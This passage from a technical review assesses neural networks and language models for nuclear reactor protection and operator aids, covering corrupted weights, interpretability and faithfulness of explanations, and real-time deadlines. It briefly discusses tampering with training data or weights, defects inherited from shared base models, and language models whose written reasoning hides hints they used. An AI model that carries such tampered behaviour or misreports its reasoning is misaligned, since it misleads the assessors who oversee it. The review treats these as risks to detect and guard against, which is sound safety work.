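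The results also depend on the settings. With the settings that performed best on the training data, about 500 wrong estimates passed the filter in the group of similar accidents. Shorthill and colleagues call the filter's output an "instantaneous success rate", but it is a similarity score. Engineers can raise it by choosing a wider setting without changing the network, so they should not use it as a failure probability in a plant's risk calculations. The team acknowledges that its reliability formula may be incomplete, and one version gave erratic results.

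Four channels running the same network and filter would also tend to reject an estimate together. If each rejection counted as a vote to trip, a pump problem that the control system could have handled might often cause an unnecessary shutdown. DARE therefore looks more suitable for a control system that can switch to a conventional method than for a reactor protection system.

### Corrupted weights

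A fault in a computer's memory can change a stored weight. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. An 8-bit integer limits the damage because it has only 256 possible values. If those values represent weights from −1 to just under 1, flipping the top bit turns 0.5 into −0.5.

The effect of a flipped bit depends on which weight it hits. The two-input network trips when 2*p* + 0.01*T* − 36 is greater than zero. Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.01 gives about 3.4 × 10³⁶, so the channel signals a trip immediately. Flipping the same bit of the 2 gives exactly zero, so the channel no longer responds to pressure and would not signal a trip until the coolant exceeded 3,600 degrees.

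Voting works well against corrupted weights if the corruption occurs at random in one channel's memory. Error-correcting memory, which stores extra check bits with the data, can typically repair one wrong bit in a word and detect two. The channel can also regularly compare a checksum of its weights with a stored value. Conventional software needs similar protection for its setpoints. None of these measures helps if the supplier installs the same wrong weights in every channel and calculates the stored checksum from them.

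### Slow changes in the plant, and tampering

Wear and ageing can make a network inaccurate even when every sensor works correctly. Suppose a network infers coolant flow from pump speed, and wear reduces the flow at each speed by 2 per cent. All four channels will agree on a flow that is about 2 per cent too high. A written formula could contain the same outdated assumption, but engineers could correct it without retraining a network.

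Plant staff can look for such changes by regularly comparing the network's output with an independent measurement. They should take the network out of service when the two differ by more than a set limit. The comparison can find only errors larger than the measurement's uncertainty.

Tampering with the training data or the finished weights could also affect every channel. Li and colleagues warn that defects in a shared base model are likely to pass to the models adapted from it. A digital signature can show that the installed weights are the ones the supplier approved, but not that the training data were sound. Ordinary tests may also miss tampering that affects only rare inputs. Better protection includes strict control of the data, tests by a separate team on data the developer never handled, and a channel whose logic is written rather than trained.

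Detecting false signals during operation is less dependable, as the PUR-1 tests on new data showed.

### Which fault-tolerance claims testers can verify

For a small network, testers can check many individual faults exhaustively. With four inputs, there are four ways to lose one sensor and six ways to lose two, so testers can repeat the whole test set for each. The earlier trip network has 301 weights and constants, or 9,632 bits in 32-bit arithmetic. Testing each single-bit fault on 1,000 cases takes fewer than ten million runs of a very small calculation. Formal verification can cover whole ranges of sensor error. Testers can also inject faults to confirm that the surrounding checks make the channel vote for a trip.

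Large networks are much harder to check this way. The verification competition's image classifier, with 138 million weights, would have about 4.4 billion possible single-bit faults, so testers would have to sample the faults and rely on memory protection.

Verifying that different networks fail independently is much harder. Suppose two networks each fail once in 1,000 demands and a supplier claims that β is no higher than 0.1. The networks should then fail together no more than about once in 10,000 demands. Supporting that claim at 95 per cent confidence takes about 30,000 independent tests without a joint failure, the same number as for a single system with that failure probability. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that subjective arguments are too weak to justify assuming independence without such tests.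 Simulated tests share the simulator's mistakes, so an assessor would have little basis for setting β much below 1 for networks trained on the same simulator.

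## Interpretability and whether an explanation counts as evidence

Engineers can test a neural network and inject faults into it without learning why it gives a particular answer. Whether they need to know why, and in how much detail, depends on who wants the explanation.

### Operators, assessors and investigators

An operator facing an alarm has minutes to decide whether to believe a diagnosis. An assessor has months, but must judge how the network will behave in untested situations. After something goes wrong, an investigator needs to find out what happened and how to prevent a recurrence.

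*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) similarly distinguishes comprehensibility from traceability. Automation is comprehensible if operators can understand and predict it, and traceable if plant owners and regulators can work out how and why it failed. The report describes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a failure of transparency. Boeing had intended one of the aircraft's automatic functions to work without the pilots noticing.

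An explanation that suits one of these people may be of little use to another. A plant diagram with the suspect pump in red can help an operator at a glance, but an assessor needs to know how the software identified that pump.

### Readable models and added explanations

Some models are built so that a reviewer can follow the calculation behind each answer. The earlier trip rule, 2*p* + 0.01*T* − 36 > 0, and small decision trees are examples. A reviewer can also follow PRO-AID, the Argonne program that diagnoses faults by comparing sensor readings with a physics model, because each diagnosis follows from a list of mismatches. But a model that engineers can read may still be unclear to operators. Researchers who built a control-room display for PRO-AID found that its raw output was not in a language people could use.

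Developers usually explain a deep network's answers afterwards, using a second program that analyses the network and produces a simplified account of each answer. This account can be wrong even when the answer is right, so an assessor who relies on it must validate both programs.

### How Shapley attribution divides the credit

Shapley attribution, one of the best-known added explanations, adapts a 1950s rule for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game. It treats the inputs as the players and the network's output as the winnings.

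Suppose the output is 0 with neither sensor, 4 with only sensor A, 2 with only sensor B, and 10 with both. If A joins first, it adds 4. If A joins after B, it raises the output from 2 to 10, adding 8. A's credit is the average, 6. B adds 2 if it joins first and 6 if it joins second, so its credit is 4. The two credits add up to the full output of 10.

With more sensors, the method averages over every order in which they could be added, so it needs the output for every combination. Four sensors have 16 combinations and ten have 1,024. A network with 391 inputs has more than 10¹¹⁷, so the software has to estimate the credits or take shortcuts.

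A network can't normally run with an input missing, so "without sensor A" means the software replaces A's reading with a baseline value, often the average in the training data. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) shows that for a linear model, each input's credit is its weight multiplied by its difference from the baseline.

The choice of baseline can change the explanation completely. Suppose the trip rule receives a pressure of 16.8 megapascals and a temperature of 280 degrees. Its output is 0.4, so it trips the reactor.

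| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Credit to pressure | Credit to temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full power (15.5 megapascals, 300 degrees) | −2.0 | +2.6 | −0.2 |
| Shut down (2.5 megapascals, 50 degrees) | −30.5 | +28.6 | +2.3 |

The temperature counted slightly against the trip when compared with full power, but in favour of it when compared with a cold, shut-down plant. Both statements are correct, but an operator would probably want the first and could not tell from the credits alone which comparison was on the screen.

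### Why correlated sensors make the credits unreliable

Plant sensors often measure closely related quantities. *Enhancing Nuclear Power Plant Safety and Reliability* (Najar and Wang, 2024) uses Shapley attribution to explain a network that predicts the temperature of the fuel's metal cladding in simulated loss-of-coolant accidents. The network's ten inputs include the temperatures of the coolant leaving the reactor (the hot leg) and returning to it (the cold leg), as well as the average coolant temperature.

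Suppose the average temperature is always exactly halfway between the hot-leg and cold-leg temperatures. If the hot leg rises by 20 degrees and the cold leg by 10, the average rises by 15. The three models below then give the same output in every state the plant can be in.

| Model | Credit to hot leg | Credit to cold leg | Credit to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0 | +15 |
| 0.5 × hot leg + 0.5 × cold leg | +10 | +5 | 0 |
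| 6 × average − 2.5 × hot leg − 2.5 × cold leg | −50 | −25 | +90 |

No test with accurate readings could distinguish these models, yet their explanations contradict one another. The method replaces some readings and leaves others unchanged, which creates impossible states, such as a higher hot-leg temperature with the same average temperature. A network that was not trained on such states could produce almost any output for them.

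The credits describe how each model would respond to a faulty sensor. If the average reading drifts by 1 degree, the third model's output changes by 6. But the credits do not show which physical change caused the prediction. Najar and Wang found that steam generator pressure mattered most, followed by the three coolant temperatures for the cladding prediction, and considered this ranking reasonable. Because the inputs are so closely linked, retraining the network could change the order. Najar and Wang also concluded that the explanations establish operators' trust, although they did not test any operators.

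### Do explanations agree, and are they faithful?

Early studies found that popular feature attribution methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four benchmarks. The median rank correlation between methods treated as interchangeable was below 0.5, where 1 means two methods rank the inputs identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no method can meet all of a short list of intuitive requirements. Some of the disagreement between methods is harmless, because methods with different baselines calculate different quantities.

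Thackshanaramana kept the explanation method the same and changed the model, making 93,510 comparisons on 24 datasets between models that gave the same answer. In 35.4 per cent of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the two explanations was below 0.5. Explanations from models of the same kind mostly agreed, but those from decision-tree models and linear models often did not. Each explanation may still be right about its own model, since two models can reach the same yes-or-no answer in different ways. An operator should therefore read "pressure was the main reason" as a statement about the network, not the plant.

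An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model behaves for a given input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three of the measures researchers use for faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One measure, sufficiency, is how much of the model's output remains when only the inputs cited in the explanation are kept, and another, comprehensiveness, is how much is lost when those inputs are removed.

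These two measures can easily conflict in a plant with redundant sensors. Suppose a network's output is 10 with sensors A, B and C. A alone gives 6 and B alone gives 2, so an explanation that names A scores higher on sufficiency. But removing A only lowers the output to 9, because C carries much the same information, while removing B lowers it to 5. An explanation that names B therefore scores higher on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the right measure depends on the explanation's purpose. An assessor who wants to know which sensor failure could block a trip should probably choose comprehensiveness.

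*Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that tests which delete or insert inputs can rank explanation methods very differently depending on the baseline, the values that replace the deleted inputs. A supplier who reports that an explanation passed a faithfulness test should therefore state both the measure and the baseline.

### Explained diagnosis in nuclear plants

*Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports a deletion test on a network that recognises 15 abnormal events from 391 readings. The network was 99.98 per cent accurate on new scenarios from a plant simulator. The researchers explained its answers with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output and divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. For example, if two inputs contribute 3 and 1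 to a unit with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2.

The team then took up to ten of the readings that relevance propagation ranked as most relevant and replaced them, one after another, with their normal values. This reduced the network's performance more than replacing readings selected using two other methods, which suggests that relevance propagation was the most faithful of the three. But performance still averaged about 94 per cent over the ten steps. The network could mostly work without the readings used to explain its output, probably because so many others carried similar information.

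The display for operators simplifies the explanation further by leaving out evidence against the diagnosis and showing only components on one path of physical flow from the fault. In a simulated leak from a steam generator tube, the essential service water system was among the three systems most relevant to the network's diagnosis, but the display omitted it because operators would not have understood the connection. The omission is sensible for a busy operator, but an assessor would want to see that system's relevance, since it could mean that the network relies on a quirk of the simulator.

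Shin and colleagues did not test the display with operators. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a design that shows several possible diagnoses with confidence levels, reasons and the time left before a trip. Cho and Lee have not tested it with operators either, but they plan to do so on a simulator.

### What happens to operators' decisions

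Diagnostic aids for operators long predate deep learning. In a 1991 experiment at Norway's Halden Reactor Project, a rule-based program called DISKET improved the quality of operators' diagnoses on a full plant simulator, according to *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System*. This result shows the value of the aid as a whole. To measure the value of an explanation, experimenters must give all operators the same AI output and only some of them the explanation.

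*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) describes two experiments outside the nuclear industry, in which factory workers looked for defective products and radiologists looked for lung lesions. All saw an AI system's score, and those who also saw a heat map explaining the score performed better. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, asked 30 people to diagnose spacecraft faults. Explanations improved both their performance and their trust. The AI system's accuracy affected their performance but not their trust, which is worrying because people should trust a less accurate system less.

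The best evidence for nuclear plants comes from three simulator experiments with licensed crews, which Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) report in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. In the first two, crews performed better when displays showed what automatic controllers and protections were doing. In the third, where automation carried out whole procedures, the researchers did not find the same benefit. The experiments did not test explanations of a neural network's diagnosis, but they are a good reason not to assume that such explanations will help.

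Idaho National Laboratory had three licensed crews try an operator aid that uses PRO-AID (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2017, *Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)*). PRO-AID identified a small coolant leak within 18 seconds, while the plant's alarms took 26 minutes. In another scenario, a pump seal leaked too slowly to set off any alarm, and operators using the aid diagnosed the leak within two minutes. The operators liked the aid but worried that a wrong diagnosis could draw their attention away from the real fault. The evaluation was largely qualitative.

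Operators from the Palo Verde plant in Arizona have also worked through scenarios with and without the aid. Menser (2024), in *Staying Ahead of the Curve*, says that researchers collected eye-tracking data, simulator logs and questionnaires, but gives no results from them. Richard Vilim of Argonne told Menser that the main challenge would be convincing regulators that the aid does not distract operators.

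Because operators worry about wrong diagnoses, a trial should measure whether explanations help crews correct them without rejecting right ones. If an aid is right in 90 per cent of events, crews who always accept its diagnosis will also be right in 90 per cent. If an explanation helps them to correct half of the wrong diagnoses, and they never reject a right one, they will reach 95 per cent. If it only makes every diagnosis more convincing, they will stay at 90 per cent and misdiagnose some events that they would have diagnosed correctly by themselves. Researchers can distinguish these outcomes only if the trial includes events that the aid gets wrong.

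### PRO-AID's language-model layer

Argonne has since added a language model, GPT-4, to put PRO-AID's diagnoses into words. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes the program that connects the two, called the symbolic engine. The engine stores a graph linking each mismatch to sensors, components and possible faults, and calculates statistics from recent readings. When an operator asks a question, the engine gives GPT-4 the relevant facts. It had to be selective because GPT-4 could take in only about 12 pages of text at the time.

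The researchers tested the system on Argonne's sodium purification loop by adding a false 10 degrees to one temperature sensor's reading. About a minute later, five mismatches appeared, a combination consistent with only one possible fault. The language model named the right sensor, listed the evidence and explained why seven other faults did not fit.

Some of its other answers were weaker. It correctly identified a second sensor as working normally, but the statistics it cited included increasingly inconsistent readings, which hardly support that conclusion. Its summary of the sensors involved also left out four from its own detailed list, apparently because their values are calculated instead of measured.

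In a press release quoted in Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, Argonne said that the engine limits what the model can output and so "acts to eliminate hallucinations", or false statements presented as fact. The research paper supports only a weaker claim, because the engine it describes controls the information that goes into the model, and the paper mentions no program that checks the answer. Good information makes mistakes less likely, but a model can still misreport it. A simple check could compare every sensor and fault named in the answer with the engine's graph, although it would not catch faulty reasoning about the right sensor.

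A similar arrangement has worked well for writing plant documents. In *Automating Cause-Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (2026), a smaller model received only structured facts about each fault and the required response. A qualitative check of its descriptions found no invented equipment. Neither project measured an error rate, and the Argonne paper covers a single injected fault. Supporting a claim that fewer than one explanation in 100 is wrong would take about 300 varied cases without an error. When a journalist asked what safeguards were in place for PRO-AID, Argonne declined to comment, according to Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI; AI for Nuclear Power?*

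### Written reasoning and the network's internal workings

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence against reading this text as a record of how they reached the answer. In several experiments, researchers put a hint in the question, and models often used it without mentioning it in their reasoning. Models may also keep writing out steps long after they have settled on an answer. The written reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. An assessor can therefore use it to look for mistakes, but should not accept it as proof of how the model reached its answer.

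Other researchers study the network's internal values directly. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) translates these values into representative words, layer by layer, and compares them with the written reasoning. The idea is that faithful and unfaithful reasoning leave different patterns. An assessor could use such a method to flag a particular explanation as suspect.

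Internal analysis can also suggest experiments. Suppose one unit in a diagnosis network seems to represent whether a pump is running. An engineer can force that unit to zero and see whether the diagnosis changes. If it does, the unit matters in that case. But the experiment cannot show that the unit has no other role, or that the network never reaches the same diagnosis without it. For a network with millions of weights, nobody can yet give an assessor a complete account of what each unit does and how the network reaches its diagnoses.

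### Does a safety case need an explanation?

The IAEA's 2025 guidance calls explainability a critical factor for AI in nuclear plants and says it usually takes priority over predictive accuracy in safety-critical applications. Najar and Wang also argue that good performance alone does not justify relying on a model whose workings are hidden. The best argument for this is that an engineer who could see how a network reaches its outputs might notice that it relies on a quirk of the simulator. Tests on the same simulator would miss this.

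The opposing view is that regulators should judge a system by its tested behaviour. The IAEA describes performance-based regulation, in which a regulator sets the safety outcome and leaves the method open. Regulators already license human operators based on examinations and simulator sessions, without inspecting how their brains work. An explanation that misrepresents how a system reached its output could make a plant less safe by giving people false confidence. The comparison with operators has limits, though, because safety cases generally assume that people fail much more often than a reactor protection system is allowed to.

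Part of this dispute arises because "explanation" can mean two things. In a readable model, the explanation is the calculation itself, so an assessor can use it directly as evidence. An explanation added to a network is a claim about that network and needs its own evidence. The IAEA similarly says that anyone who uses an explainability technique to support a safety claim should understand how the technique works and what its output implies about the system's performance.

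Added explanations are therefore more useful for raising doubts than for settling them. If an explanation points to the service water system, an engineer can change those readings in the simulator and see whether the diagnosis changes. The result is useful evidence even if the explanation was wrong. The assessor learns much less from an explanation merely looking sensible, because an unfaithful one can look sensible too. Tests alone cannot support the lowest failure probabilities, and an added explanation does not necessarily make up the difference. RegLab's participants reached a compatible conclusion, that explainability alone is insufficient where the safety implications are high.

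### Explanations that reviewers can check today

Reviewers can reconstruct a sample of decisions from a small, readable model and count how many they get right, but they cannot yet do this reliably for a deep network.

Reviewers can check Shapley credits exactly if the network has few inputs and the supplier states the baseline. They can also retrain the network several times to see whether the ranking of inputs is stable. Neither check shows that the top-ranked input was the physical cause of an event. No one can yet verify that a language model's written reasons are the ones that produced its answer.

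Simulator trials can show whether an explanation improves operators' decisions, but they need more than a few crews. If three crews out of three diagnose a fault correctly, the 95 per cent lower confidence bound on the success rate is only about 37 per cent. No published trial appears to have measured how explanations of a neural network's diagnoses change the decisions of licensed nuclear operators.

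If a plant records the inputs and keeps the exact weights and software, investigators can replay a fixed network's decision and change one reading at a time to see what would have altered it. They still cannot say why training produced those weights, or list every other situation in which the network would make the same mistake.

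## Real-time performance and whether a deadline can be guaranteed

A reactor protection system has about a second to make a decision. *Reviewing Real-Time Performance of Nuclear Reactor Safety Systems* (Preckshot, 1993) defines a real-time system as one that must produce a correct output before a stated deadline, so a correct answer that arrives late counts as a failure. Hard real-time systems, such as reactor protection, cannot tolerate any missed deadlines, while soft ones can tolerate a few.

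A computer can be fast on average and still miss its deadlines. Suppose a computer responds in 10 milliseconds on 9,999 cycles out of 10,000 and takes two seconds on the other. Its average is 10.2 milliseconds, but at 20 cycles a second it stalls about every eight minutes. The NRC calls a computer deterministic only if the delay between stimulus and response has a guaranteed maximum and minimum, so a fixed network that always gives the same answer could still fail to qualify.

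Preckshot cites the French Controbloc P20, a reactor protection system, as an example of a timing failure. Part of the system performed too poorly to protect the reactor and would have cost too much to repair, so the French replaced it with a simpler, more predictable system.

### How much time each task has

Automatic protection usually has to act within about a second. The timing of control loops varies more. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) gives the Purdue research reactor's operating cycle as under one second, and *BALLAST* (2026), on the security of industrial control systems, considers polling cycles of 100 to 500 milliseconds. Fusion experiments are much faster. According to *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026), the British MAST-U machine updates the shape of its plasma, a very hot ionised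 gas, every 0.1 milliseconds.

Operators have far longer to act. Under ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a power reactor should need no human intervention for about 30 minutes after a safety system starts, and faults that develop faster should trigger automatic protection. The guide also quotes the IAEA's example of 30 minutes for control room actions and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant. European regulators count this time from the initiating event, while ONR counts it from when the operators become aware of the event.

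A diagnostic aid that takes 20 seconds is therefore easily fast enough for operators, although far too slow to trip the reactor. However, Preckshot notes that investigators have linked slow computer responses to many operator errors, and that a slow display may lead operators to take an action that forces the protection system to intervene.

Maintenance has the loosest deadlines. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) describes software that schedules pump maintenance month by month, so even an hour's delay would hardly matter.

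### A response-time budget

Designers divide the time available for a trip among the parts of a channel. Lee, Han and colleagues (2016), engineers at a Korean design company, give a full example for the APR1400, a large pressurised water reactor. The reactor must trip when the water level in a steam generator falls too low, and the accident analysis allows 1,250 milliseconds for this trip.

| Step | Time in the response-time analysis (milliseconds) |
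|---|---|
| Level sensor and transmitter | 200 |
| Signal conditioning | 50 |
| Reading the input | 20 |
| Comparing the level with the setpoint | 58 |
| Built-in time delay | 480 |
| Sending the result to the voting logic | 13 |
| Voting | 34 |
| Output module and relay | 37 |
| Trip switchgear | 100 |
| Total | 992 |

KEPCO & KHNP's *Response Time Analysis of Safety I&C System* defines the response time as the time from when the level passes the setpoint at the sensor to when the switchgear cuts power to the control rod mechanisms. The rods then need more time to fall. The built-in delay is probably meant to stop a brief dip in the level from tripping the reactor.

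In tests of eight channels, measured response times ranged from 748 to 819 milliseconds. They were shorter than the calculated total partly because the analysis assumes worst-case conditions. *Response Time Analysis and Test of Protection System Instrument Channels* recommends testing a channel from sensor to switchgear in a single test. If that is impractical, engineers can test groups of components and combine the results.

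The steps from reading the input through to the relay take 642 milliseconds, and the designers allowed 705. A supplier who wanted to add a neural network to this channel would therefore have 63 milliseconds to run it.

Sampling could use up much of that time. If the network's processor reads its inputs every 20 milliseconds, a change just after one reading isn't picked up until the next, 20 milliseconds later. If the processor sends its answer at the end of the cycle, the total delay can reach 40 milliseconds, which is within the limit. With a 50-millisecond cycle, the delay can reach 100 milliseconds, which is too long however fast the network is. A network that needs several readings to produce an answer would take longer.

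### Why a fixed network is easy to time

A feed-forward network, in which data pass once from input to output, does the same arithmetic for every reading, whereas the amount of arithmetic in much hand-written code varies. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) describes a control program that improves its answer step by step until the answer is good enough. The program runs a fixed number of steps in each cycle of an industrial controller, which limits how long each cycle takes but not how many cycles the program needs.

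Suppose a network has 64 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units and one output. It needs 64 × 128 = 8,192 multiplications for the first hidden layer, 128 × 128 = 16,384 for the second and 128 for the output, for a total of 24,704. A processor that performs 100 million multiplications a second, along with the matching additions, would finish them in about 0.25 milliseconds.

This figure leaves out the time needed to fetch the weights from memory. *Hidden Costs for Inference with Deep Network on Embedded System Devices* (Lee, Choi and Park, 2026) compared ten image-recognition models on a small computer and found that the number of multiplications was a limited guide to their running time. On the cautious assumption that every weight comes from slow main memory and takes 100 nanoseconds to arrive, fetching them adds 2.5 milliseconds. The total of about 2.7 milliseconds is still a small part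 of the 63 available.

### What makes the timing uncertain

The cautious assumption matters because the time a processor takes to fetch a weight depends on what it was doing before. Processors keep recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories. The weights in this example take up about 100 kilobytes, but the innermost cache on many processors holds only 32 kilobytes, so the weights cannot all fit in it at once.

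Other programs on the same processor can cause much longer delays. Chen, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?*, timed 11 networks on a real-time computer at DIII-D, a fusion experiment in California. One network with 160,000 weights normally took about a third of a millisecond and had a deadline of one millisecond. When four other programs shared its processor core under ordinary scheduling, it missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines. When the researchers gave the network priority, it missed none, and its slowest response was 0.34 milliseconds.

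Using several cores doesn't fully solve this problem, because they usually share memory. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, split a neural network for images across four cores for possible use in aircraft. The cores interfered heavily with one another while loading the input. One layer also took much longer in one of ten measurements than in the others, so a developer who took only five might well have missed it.

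Graphics processors are harder to predict, which *MultiVic* (2025) attributes to the way they execute programs and to competition for shared memory. Chen and colleagues found that nine kinds of network could share one graphics processor without missing a deadline. When they added two larger networks, the networks that ran most often missed 8.8 per cent of their deadlines, and giving them priority did not prevent this. The researchers met every deadline only by merging the networks that ran at the same rate.

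Reducing the load on a graphics processor can also cause missed deadlines. When Chen's team moved the small networks to an ordinary core, the graphics processor had less to do and sometimes lowered its clock speed. One of the large networks then missed 112 deadlines, although it had missed none when all the networks shared the graphics processor. Engineers therefore need to test the exact combination of programs that the plant will use. The problem also affects designs in which several different networks vote. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) points out that these designs need timing guarantees as well as accurate predictions.

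Vendor libraries, the ready-made software that runs a trained network, also cause delays. *ANIRA* (2025) tested three common ones for real-time audio. All three requested memory from the operating system while running the network, and one also waited for locks, which stop two parts of a program from using the same data at once. Either operation can take an unpredictable amount of time. Developers can avoid this by converting the network into plain code that reserves all its memory in advance.

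The NRC's *Guidance on Digital Computer Real-Time Performance* (2015), a draft revision, advises designers to avoid interrupts, multitasking and schedules the computer works out as it runs. Designers who use them must explain how to control the risk. This advice predates most interest in neural networks for reactors, but following it would mean giving up much of what makes a standard AI computer convenient.

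### Simple processors and programmable logic

Engineers can make execution time more predictable by choosing simpler hardware. If a program runs alone on a small processor with predictable memory, static timing analysis can calculate an upper limit on its execution time. The analysis adds up the longest time each instruction can take along the slowest path through the code.

Another option is a programmable logic chip, or FPGA, which engineers configure as a circuit for one network. A circuit with 128 multipliers could complete the 24,704 multiplications above in 193 steps. At 100 million steps a second, that takes about two microseconds, plus a few steps to add up and pass on the results. The circuit takes the same number of steps every time. *Real-Time Plasma State Prediction via FPGA-Accelerated Quantized Recurrent Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2026) explains why such a circuit appeals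 to fusion researchers, whose controllers may need to predict the results of many possible actions within a single cycle.

Published timing figures include calculated limits, slowest measured times and averages. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) calculated limits for a slow but predictable processor. *Real-Time, Energy-Efficient, Sampling-Based Optimal Control via FPGA Acceleration* (2026) measured a path-following controller on three kinds of chip.

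| Task | Hardware | Time (milliseconds) | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion network, 3,000 weights | One server processor core | 0.005 | Slowest of about 20,000 |
| Fusion network, 3,000 weights | Graphics processor | 0.069 | Slowest of about 20,000 |
| Fusion network, 1.4 million weights | One server processor core | 0.205 | Slowest of about 5,000 |
| Fusion network, 1.4 million weights | Graphics processor | 0.117 | Slowest of about 5,000 |
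| Network with fixed-point numbers | Predictable 50-megahertz processor | 752 | Calculated limit |
| Same network with floating-point numbers | Predictable 50-megahertz processor | 30,381 | Calculated limit |
| Path-following controller | Programmable logic chip | 2.3 | Average |
| Path-following controller | Embedded graphics processor | 7.2 | Average |
| Path-following controller | Ordinary processor | 17.4 | Average |

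The fusion results suggest that a network small enough for reactor protection would gain nothing from a graphics processor, because the processor would spend most of its time copying data and starting calculations. The number format matters more on a simple processor. Fixed-point numbers, which keep a set number of digits after the point, made the calculated limit 40 times shorter. They also change the network slightly, so the supplier would have to repeat the accuracy tests and any formal proofs.

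Programmable logic has the most convincing design, but the measurements behind it are less convincing. *FPGA-Accelerated Real-Time Beam Emission Spectroscopy Diagnostics at DIII-D* (2025) takes its delay figure from a design tool's report, which can be accurate for the circuit but leaves out the links that carry data to and from the chip. The team also showed that it could load new weights while the chip was running, which is useful in research, but a plant would have to block or strictly control this.

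### Language models need a cap and a fallback

A language model writes its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time, and the number of tokens varies. If a model takes 1 second to read a question and 0.05 seconds to write each token, a 100-token answer takes 6 seconds and a 2,000-token answer takes 101 seconds. Any reasoning the model writes before its answer adds to this time.

A cap of 400 tokens would limit the wait to 21 seconds if the model kept up this speed. The model may run slower on a shared server, so the designer also needs a timer that stops it at the deadline. Theos and colleagues describe an assistant for PUR-1 with an adjustable maximum response length. The assistant can also search documents and reason in several stages, so a firm deadline would also require limiting the number of stages.

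A cap can cut off the end of an answer, which may contain the most important warning. The safest fallback is to discard the unfinished text and show operators information that does not depend on the language model. PRO-AID suits this fallback because it completes its diagnosis before the language model describes it. A language model would be a poor choice for initiating a trip even with a cap, because the fallback would have to initiate the trip whenever the model ran late.

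### What nuclear papers mean by real time

Theos and colleagues set a one-second limit on total delay for their PUR-1 digital twin, a computer model that exchanges data with the reactor. The limit covers communication and the longest chain of calculations. They measured an average communication delay of about 390 milliseconds for up to 2,000 signals, and evaluated the models' running time separately. If sending a command back to the reactor took another 390 milliseconds, only about 220 milliseconds would remain for the calculations. An average also doesn't show how often the total delay exceeds one second.

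*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) makes a weaker claim. In its main example, a digital twin simulated 345 seconds of a test facility's behaviour in 0.57 seconds, about 600 times faster than real time. That is fast enough to predict the facility's behaviour in advance, but one run cannot establish the worst-case computing time. The digital twin also underestimated the electric power by 42 per cent.

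Results from a workstation may not carry over to plant hardware. *BALLAST* reports that one network took an average of 8.67 milliseconds on a workstation core and 165.4 milliseconds on the processor of a small embedded computer, 19 times as long. These tests used batches of 32 sets of readings, while a decision needs three. *BALLAST* projects that the embedded computer would process three sets within the 50-millisecond budget, but that budget would shrink to 10 milliseconds with a 100-millisecond polling cycle.

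Some fusion researchers acknowledge this gap. The MAST-U team expects its networks to run fast enough on the control hardware but has not yet demonstrated this. *A packet-level digital hardware twin for commissioning megahertz diagnostic edge AI* (2026) states that its delays come from an assumed model, which should be replaced with measurements.

Chen and colleagues provide the evidence closest to what a nuclear assessor would want, because they used the experiment's own computers and reported the slowest responses. But they used random inputs and ran each test for only 20 seconds, or 20,000 cycles at 1,000 cycles a second. Even if the cycles were independent, 20,000 without a missed deadline would show only that the chance of a miss in each cycle is below about 0.00015, at 95 per cent confidence. That would still allow an average of one miss about every seven seconds. No published work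 appears to give a worst-case time for a neural network on the hardware of a fission reactor's protection system.

### Which deadlines engineers can guarantee

Engineers can calculate an upper limit on response time for a small fixed network on a simple processor or programmable logic chip, then confirm it with measurements. The NRC guidance recommends combining the two methods because tests may miss the slowest case and analysis may predict delays that can never occur. The limit must cover the whole channel, including sampling and communication.

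Engineers cannot yet calculate an upper limit on running time for many faster chips. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues' analysis tool did not support the chip they were using for their image network, so they calculated the limit for a different processor and could not compare it with their measurements. For a shared graphics processor, a supplier can usually offer only measurements, which may be enough for monitoring or advice but are weak evidence for a system that trips the reactor.

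A watchdog timer can guarantee that the channel acts in time even when the network is late, by making the channel vote for a trip. An assessor can verify this without knowing the network's longest running time, as long as the timer and the voting logic work independently of the network's processor. But a network that runs 20 times a second and is late once in a million cycles would cause a spurious vote about every 14 hours. If the same cause delayed two channels together, the reactor would trip unnecessarily.

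## How the four requirements work against one another

Improving a component on one requirement often makes it worse on another. For example, a watchdog timer guarantees a deadline but causes spurious trips. How much the tradeoff matters depends on what the component does. One hypothetical network, used in three roles, can illustrate most of these conflicts.

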